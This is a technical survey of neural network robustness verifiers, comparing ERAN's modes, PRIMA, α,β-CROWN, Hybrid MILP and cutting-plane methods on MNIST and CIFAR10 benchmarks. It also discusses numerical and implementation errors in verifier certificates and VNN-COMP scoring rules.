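One reviewer of an early version of the kPoly experiments called 100 test images too few, and another asked for total running times (NeurIPS, 2019). The final paper uses more images and includes those times. For each network, Singh and colleagues took the first 1,000 test images and removed those the network misclassified. The table gives the number of images certified and the mean time per image, with PRIMA's figures from ERAN's documentation in the last column. An asterisk marks networks trained for robustness.

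| Network | ε | Images | DeepPoly | RefineZono | kPoly | PRIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×100 | 0.026 | 960 | 160, 0.3 s | 312, 310 s | 441, 307 s | 510, 159 s |
| MNIST 9×100 | 0.026 | 947 | 182, 0.4 s | 304, 411 s | 369, 171 s | 428, 301 s |
| MNIST 6×200 | 0.015 | 972 | 292, 0.5 s | 341, 570 s | 574, 187 s | 690, 224 s |
| MNIST 9×200 | 0.015 | 950 | 259, 0.9 s | 316, 860 s | 506, 464 s | 624, 395 s |
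| MNIST ConvSmall | 0.12 | 980 | 158, 3 s | 179, 707 s | 347, 477 s | 598, 42 s |
| MNIST ConvBig* | 0.3 | 929 | 711, 21 s | 648, 285 s | 736, 40 s | 775, 15 s |
| CIFAR10 ConvSmall* | 2/255 | 630 | 359, 4 s | 347, 716 s | 399, 86 s | 446, 13 s |
| CIFAR10 ConvBig* | 2/255 | 631 | 421, 43 s | 305, 592 s | 459, 346 s | 483, 176 s |
| CIFAR10 ResNet* | 8/255 | 290 | 243, 12 s | 243, 27 s | 245, 91 s | 249, 64 s |

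(Müller and colleagues point out that the networks known as 6×100 and 9×200 really have five and eight hidden layers, and they rename them accordingly. The table keeps the older names.)

Singh and colleagues ran each refinement only on images that its underlying fast analysis had failed to certify, which was DeepZ for RefineZono and DeepPoly for kPoly. kPoly therefore could not certify fewer images than DeepPoly. On the ordinary 9×200 network, it nearly doubled the count, from 259 to 506. On the four robustly trained networks, DeepPoly already did well, and kPoly added only 25, 40, 38 and 2 images.

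The mean times understate how long a hard image takes, because they include the images that DeepPoly resolved almost immediately. On the 9×200 network, DeepPoly left 691 images unresolved, and kPoly must have averaged more than ten minutes on each.

RefineZono certified fewer images than plain DeepPoly on three of the robustly trained networks, despite taking far longer. The largest gap was on CIFAR10 ConvBig, where RefineZono certified 305 images and DeepPoly certified 421. RefineZono can't do worse than DeepZ in this setup, but it can do worse than DeepPoly if its solver calls don't make up for the weaker starting point. Singh and colleagues don't investigate the reason. They write that kPoly was faster than RefineZono on every network, but in their results RefineZono was faster on ResNet.

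PRIMA certified more images than kPoly on all nine networks. The running times are only roughly comparable because the two teams used different machines and PRIMA ran partly on a GPU for the convolutional networks. On most of the convolutional networks, PRIMA also encoded some neurons near the output exactly with MILP, so its gain isn't entirely due to better joint relaxations. It's unclear how much of the increase from 347 to 598 certified images on MNIST ConvSmall comes from the new groups.

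PRIMA certifies 624 images for the 9×200 network, but the SRI Lab lists an upper bound of 911 on the number that could be certified, so up to 287 more images remain undecided. The gap is much smaller on CIFAR10 ConvSmall, where 446 images are certified out of at most 482.

Müller and colleagues also compared PRIMA with β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier that runs entirely on a GPU. β-CROWN certified slightly more images than PRIMA on the two CIFAR10 convolutional networks in the table, with totals of 462 and 493. The two verifiers certified nearly the same number on MNIST ConvBig, where PRIMA was much faster, and the same number on ResNet.

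### Recommended settings

For RefinePoly, the SRI Lab advises drawing the groups from sets of 100 neurons and allowing the final LP 100 seconds. Its other advice depends on the type of network:

| | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Extra solver work | refine bounds neuron by neuron, with LP and MILP | encode up to 100 neurons in the last one or two layers with MILP |
| Time limit | 10 s per LP or MILP | 250 s for the final MILP |

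In fully connected networks, Müller and colleagues used MILP to tighten bounds in the second ReLU layer, and found that encoding more layers this way did not scale. In convolutional networks, they used the relaxation for the large early layers and MILP to encode part of the end of the network exactly.

These settings differ greatly from the defaults. Neuron-by-neuron refinement is a separate option, and the recommended ten-second limits are ten times the default. Two people who run "RefinePoly" on the same network can therefore get quite different results.

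### An independent benchmark with the opposite result

All the comparisons so far come from the groups that built the tools. In *Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification*, Xu, Shriver and colleagues (2020) independently tested nine verifiers, including four ERAN modes. Their generator, GDVB, takes one network and property and produces variants that differ in number of neurons, number of layers, input size and perturbation size. They trained each variant five times and gave every verifier up to four hours per problem.

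They made 30 problems from an MNIST ConvBig network and 44 from DAVE-2, a network that predicts steering angles from camera images. The table shows how many each mode solved, averaged over the five trainings. A problem counts as solved if the verifier proves or refutes the property.

| ERAN mode | MNIST ConvBig (of 30) | DAVE-2 (of 44) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepZ | 11.4 | 7.2 |
| RefineZono | 10.2 | 5.8 |
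| DeepPoly | 21.0 | 18.4 |
| RefinePoly | 12.6 | 10.2 |

Both refined modes solved fewer problems than the fast analyses they build on. The drop was small for RefineZono, but RefinePoly failed to solve about 40% of the problems DeepPoly solved.

Xu and colleagues don't report their ERAN settings, or whether refinement ran only after the fast analysis had failed. That order is unlikely for RefinePoly, because it solved fewer problems than DeepPoly. If ERAN had run DeepPoly first and stopped whenever it succeeded, RefinePoly should have solved at least as many, barring crashes or similar faults. The refined runs may have failed because they ran out of time or memory, or because the settings suited these networks badly. Xu and colleagues observe only that the refined modes did less well with more layers, and they suggest generating more targeted problems to study the difference.

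The benchmark used parts of DNNV, a toolbox that runs several verifiers through one interface, which gives a weak clue about the settings. DNNV's *Usage* lists options for ERAN's mode, its LP and MILP time limits and one DeepPoly heuristic, but none for neuron-by-neuron refinement or the group sizes. If Xu and colleagues ran ERAN through DNNV, they could not have used the settings that the SRI Lab now recommends. However, they don't say that they ran it this way, and the list describes a later version of DNNV.

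The benchmark also predates PRIMA, so we can learn little from it about RefinePoly as ERAN offers it today. Its results still give a practical reason to run DeepPoly separately first and call the solver only on the problems DeepPoly can't solve, as Singh and colleagues did in their tests.

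## Later verifiers that use solvers selectively, and the reliability of solver results

Verifiers now commonly run a fast analysis first and use a solver only for what remains. Those that later outperformed ERAN rely even more heavily on the fast analysis. They split a hard problem into many cases and use the fast analysis to bound each case separately.

### Branch and bound on fast bounds

Branch and bound starts with a lower bound on the margin that is quick to compute. If that bound isn't positive, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, one where a chosen unstable ReLU is active and one where it is inactive, and computes a new bound for each. It keeps splitting until every case has a positive bound, it finds a counterexample, or time runs out.

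The small network from the kPoly paper shows why this works. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], with x₃ = x₁ + x₂, x₄ = x₁ − x₂, x₅ = ReLU(x₃), x₆ = ReLU(x₄) and x₇ = x₅ + 2x₆. Single triangles gave x₇ ≤ 5, and kPoly needed a joint constraint to reach the true maximum of 4. One split on x₅ does the same:

- If x₅ is active, x₅ = x₃, and the chord for x₆ gives x₇ ≤ x₃ + x₄ + 2 = 2x₁ + 2 ≤ 4.
- If x₅ is inactive, x₅ = 0, and x₇ = 2x₆ ≤ 4.

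Splitting on x₆ first would not have helped, because its active case still allows x₇ = 5 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. A bad choice of ReLU doubles the work without tightening the bound, and a few dozen bad choices can make a problem intractable.

The best-known verifier of this kind is α,β-CROWN. DeepPoly bounds an unstable ReLU from below with either y ≥ 0 or y ≥ x, but y ≥ αx is valid for any α between 0 and 1. α,β-CROWN tunes these slopes by gradient ascent to improve the bounds. Its β parameters bring the split conditions, such as x₃ ≥ 0, into the same calculation. None of this needs an LP solver, and a GPU can bound many cases at once. MN-BaB, which builds on ERAN and PRIMA, adds joint constraints on several ReLUs to branch and bound. It came second in the 2022 verification competition, VNN-COMP, according to *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025).

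α,β-CROWN's team won VNN-COMP for the fourth year running in 2024, as Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, reported. It also came first in July 2026, among 13 tools, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. ERAN did not take part. Solvers are still in wide use, though: at least seven of the 13 tools can call an LP or MILP solver, and α,β-CROWN itself uses a MILP encoding on smaller networks, with bounds from its own fast analysis. The runner-up, Vibecheck, combines zonotopes, tuned slopes, MILP and branch and bound on a GPU. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

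### Refining early bounds before branching

On some networks, giving branch and bound more time hardly helps. Liao and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on several of ERAN's MNIST networks. They use the corrected names, which count one layer fewer than the names above, so their 5×100 is the network called 6×100 above. Raising the time limit from 30 to 2,000 seconds reduced the share of images neither certified nor refuted from 55% to 50% on 5×100 and left it at 58% on 8×100.

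Like RefineZono, a variant called refined β-CROWN first computes very accurate bounds for the early neurons with a full MILP encoding. It then starts branch and bound from those bounds. On the four smallest networks that Liao and colleagues tested, it left 9–21% of images undecided, compared with 46–58% for plain α,β-CROWN, and took about a tenth of the time. This is strong evidence for bound refinement, since tighter early bounds helped far more than a much longer search.

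Liao and colleagues put the variant's limit at about 2,000 ReLUs, because on larger networks the solver can refine only a fraction of the neurons in reasonable time.

### Hybrid MILP: choosing which ReLUs to encode exactly

Liao and colleagues' verifier, Hybrid MILP, solves smaller MILPs than RefineZono does. RefineZono ranks neurons to decide which bounds get the most solver time, and each of its MILPs encodes all the earlier unstable ReLUs exactly. Hybrid MILP recomputes the bounds of far more neurons, including every hidden neuron after the first layer in fully connected networks. For each one, it encodes a few selected earlier ReLUs exactly and relaxes the others to triangles.

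The method has four steps:

1. It runs α,β-CROWN for 10 seconds, or 30 on larger networks, and keeps only the images that remain undecided.
2. For a neuron in the next layer, it solves one LP with every earlier unstable ReLU relaxed, and uses the solution to score those ReLUs.
3. It gives binary variables to the K highest-scoring ReLUs and solves the resulting partial MILP for the neuron's bound.
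4. After finishing a layer, it uses the new bounds in the layers that follow.

With K binary variables, the solver has at most 2ᴷ cases to check. Any K gives a valid bound because triangle relaxations only enlarge the set of possible values. Neurons in the same layer don't depend on each other's new bounds, so their solver calls can run in parallel.

The score measures how much the LP solution depends on the gap between the triangle relaxation and the real ReLU. For a ReLU directly before the neuron being maximised, it is the connecting weight times the difference between the ReLU's output in the LP solution and its correct output for the same input. In the small network above, the LP reaches x₇ = 5 with x₃ = 0, x₄ = 2, x₅ = 1 and x₆ = 2. The correct value of x₅ is 0, so x₅ scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. x₆ is already correct, so it scores 0. Encoding x₅ exactly lowers the bound by 1, from 5 to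 4, while encoding x₆ exactly leaves it at 5.

Rules that ignore the LP solution rank the wrong neuron first in this example. Huang and colleagues (2020), whose earlier method also used partial MILPs, multiplied the absolute weight by the width of the ReLU's input interval, which gives 4 for x₅ and 8 for x₆. A score that Liao and colleagues adapted from branch and bound gives 1 and 2, so it also ranks x₆ first. It uses only weights and bounds, so it doesn't account for x₆ already being correct in the LP solution.

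For ReLUs one layer further back, Hybrid MILP carries the correction forward through the layer in between. Liao and colleagues prove that a ReLU's score is at least the improvement from encoding that ReLU alone, so encoding only a ReLU with a score of zero would bring no improvement.

On the fully connected networks, they used 48 binary variables for each neuron in the second layer, at least 21 in the third and 11 in the fourth, and fewer in deeper layers, where each MILP is larger. They used at least 14 for each output neuron.

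The reported reduction of about sixfold in binary variables comes from a test on a single CIFAR10 image, in which Liao and colleagues measured the average width of the bounds in the fourth layer of a convolutional network, CNN-B-Adv. Four ReLUs chosen by their score gave the same width as 24 chosen by Huang and colleagues' rule, which can only pick ReLUs from the previous layer. Ten ReLUs chosen by Liao and colleagues' score matched 22 chosen by the score adapted from branch and bound, a reduction of about twofold. Liao and colleagues report a similar pattern on other images.

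They also compared partial MILPs with a full MILP stopped at various time limits, for one output neuron on the same image. The partial MILPs gave better bounds more than ten times faster. This is relevant to RefineZono, which also runs full encodings under a time limit, because a smaller problem solved well can give a better bound than an exact one stopped early.

The main results cover the first 100 test images for each network. The table gives the share of images left undecided and the mean time per image.

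| Network | ReLUs | ε | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | 500 | 0.026 | 50%, 1,026 s | 13%, 92 s | 13%, 46 s |
| MNIST 5×200 | 1,000 | 0.015 | 46%, 930 s | 9%, 80 s | 8%, 71 s |
| MNIST 8×100 | 800 | 0.026 | 58%, 1,163 s | 21%, 102 s | 15%, 61 s |
| MNIST 8×200 | 1,600 | 0.015 | 54%, 1,083 s | 16%, 83 s | 8%, 78 s |
| MNIST 6×500 | 3,000 | 0.035 | 50%, 1,002 s | – | 10%, 402 s |
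| CIFAR10 CNN-B-Adv | 16,634 | 2/255 | 20%, 373 s | – | 11%, 417 s |
| CIFAR10 ResNet | 107,496 | 8/255 | 0%, 2 s | – | 0%, 2 s |

On the six hard networks, the undecided share falls from 20–58% to 8–15%, with mean times of 46 to 417 seconds. The short α,β-CROWN run was limited to 10 seconds on the first four networks and 30 seconds on 6×500 and CNN-B-Adv. After this run, the number of binary variables largely determined the running time.

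On the smallest networks, the comparison with plain α,β-CROWN overstates Hybrid MILP's advantage, because refined β-CROWN performs better there. Compared with refined β-CROWN, Hybrid MILP ties on 5×100, is one image ahead on 5×200, and leaves half as many images undecided on 8×200. Its clearest advantage is that it still works on networks too large for full MILP refinement. On CNN-B-Adv, which has over two million parameters, it decided nine more images per hundred than α,β-CROWN in roughly the same time.

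The ResNet has over 200 times as many ReLUs as the 5×100 network, but its training makes it easy to verify, and α,β-CROWN left no cases for the solver.

On the network listed here as 8×200, PRIMA left up to 287 of 1,000 images undecided, and Hybrid MILP left 8 of 100. The image sets differ, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Cutting planes and partial joint constraints

A cutting plane is an extra linear constraint that removes fractional solutions from a relaxed MILP without removing any valid whole-number solution. GCP-CROWN adds cutting planes generated by a MIP solver to the fast bounds used in branch and bound, and it can use these cuts even if the solver never finishes. On CNN-B-Adv, it certified 48.5% of images in 58 seconds on average, compared with 46.5% in 32 seconds for β-CROWN and 38% in 344 seconds for PRIMA, in results that Liao and colleagues reproduce from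 the GCP-CROWN paper. At most 65% could be certified. BICCOS (2024) infers its cuts from branches that the verifier has already ruled out. For example, if the verifier has proved that no counterexample has ReLU 1 active and ReLU 2 inactive, every counterexample must satisfy a₁ − a₂ ≤ 0, where aᵢ is 1 if ReLU i is active and 0 if it is inactive. A cut that lists all the splits of a ruled-out branch is useless elsewhere in the search tree, because every other branch differs in at least one split. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the list, which makes the cut exclude more cases. The 2026 version of α,β-CROWN includes both methods.

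Partial multi-neuron relaxation limits joint constraints to a few neurons. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, start with DeepPoly, score the unstable neurons with a rule adapted from branching, and pick the two or three highest-scoring neurons in one layer. They compute joint constraints for that group and use LPs to tighten bounds across the network, for up to ten rounds. They added this as a first step to Marabou, a verifier that otherwise uses DeepPoly bounds, and tested it on 344 MNIST robustness problems with a limit of 14,100 seconds each. Marabou solved 301 problems with the new step, 202 without it, and 94 when they generated joint constraints for nearly all neurons instead. Most of the gain came from one network with eight layers of 100 neurons, which accounted for 65 of the 99 extra problems. That network uses LeakyReLU,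 which has a small slope for negative inputs, so the result may not carry over to ordinary ReLU networks. Many easy problems also took longer to solve.

### Errors in the rules and errors in the computation

All these methods are sound on paper, but a certificate also depends on the program that computed it.

ProveSound, the 2025 tool that proved RefineZono's ReLU and affine rules sound, checks only the mathematics of a rule, and its proofs cover networks of any architecture. The user writes the rule in a small specification language. ProveSound then builds a symbolic fragment representing every part of a network where the rule could apply, and passes the resulting formula to an automated theorem prover. This check would catch a wrong slope in RefineZono's ReLU band, for example. Checking ERAN's code as well would be much harder, because existing verification libraries are large programs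 that mix the mathematics with complex memory operations, as Singh and colleagues explain.

The LP and MILP solver can also introduce numerical errors, because it uses floating-point arithmetic and accepts small violations of the constraints. The SRI Lab excludes it from ERAN's floating-point guarantee. If a neuron's true minimum is −10⁻⁷ but the solver returns 10⁻⁷, RefineZono will wrongly treat the ReLU as stable and pass the error to every later layer. An error this small should rarely change the answer unless the final margin is tiny or later weights are very large, but the certificate is no longer a strict proof.

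A verifier can guard against solver error in an LP with fairly little computation. Along with its answer, the solver returns a set of multipliers for the constraints, and any multipliers with the right signs yield a valid bound when the variables have known ranges. The verifier can therefore recompute the bound from them with outward rounding. A MILP bound is harder to check this way because it depends on every case in the solver's search.

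In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (ICML, 2026), Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues looked for wrong answers in practice. They built 225 problems designed to be robust and ran five verifiers on them, with a limit of 600 seconds. In one construction, the inputs of two ReLUs always add up to the same positive number, so the two can never both be inactive. But each looks unstable on its own, and a relaxation that treats them separately may allow both outputs to be 0. In another construction, they used a MILP to compute the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example, then set ε just below it.

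| Verifier | Correctly "robust" | Wrongly "not robust" | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute the wrong answers mainly to numerical tolerances. Several verifiers gave wrong answers when ε was 99.9% of the exact distance. However, some of the disagreements between verifiers and labels near the boundary could be errors in the labels. The exact distance in 31 problems comes from a floating-point MILP solver, and the labels of 22 others, on polynomial networks, are based on a numerical search that found no violation.

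A wrong "not robust" answer is less dangerous than a false certificate because anyone can check it by running the network on the supposed counterexample, while a false certificate has no such easy check. All 225 problems were meant to be robust, so this test could not expose false certificates. Troxell and colleagues found some in a separate test on non-robust problems and traced them to a programming bug in one verifier, which they do not name. A network is not robust if even one wrong label can beat the correct one. The verifier's MILP step checked several wrong labels but appeared to return only the last result, so it could report a network as robust when an earlier label had a counterexample and the last did not. Neither a soundness proof for the relaxation nor more careful rounding would have caught the bug, which the developers have since fixed.

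VNN-COMP changed its tolerance rules in 2026. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. A counterexample's input must now meet its constraints exactly. If the network's output misses the required condition by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that reported the counterexample still gets full points, but its answer no longer counts against a tool that certified the property.

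A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a correct one. But the organisers usually don't know the true answer in advance, so when tools disagree, the one claiming a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. A false certificate can therefore escape the penalty if no other tool finds a counterexample.
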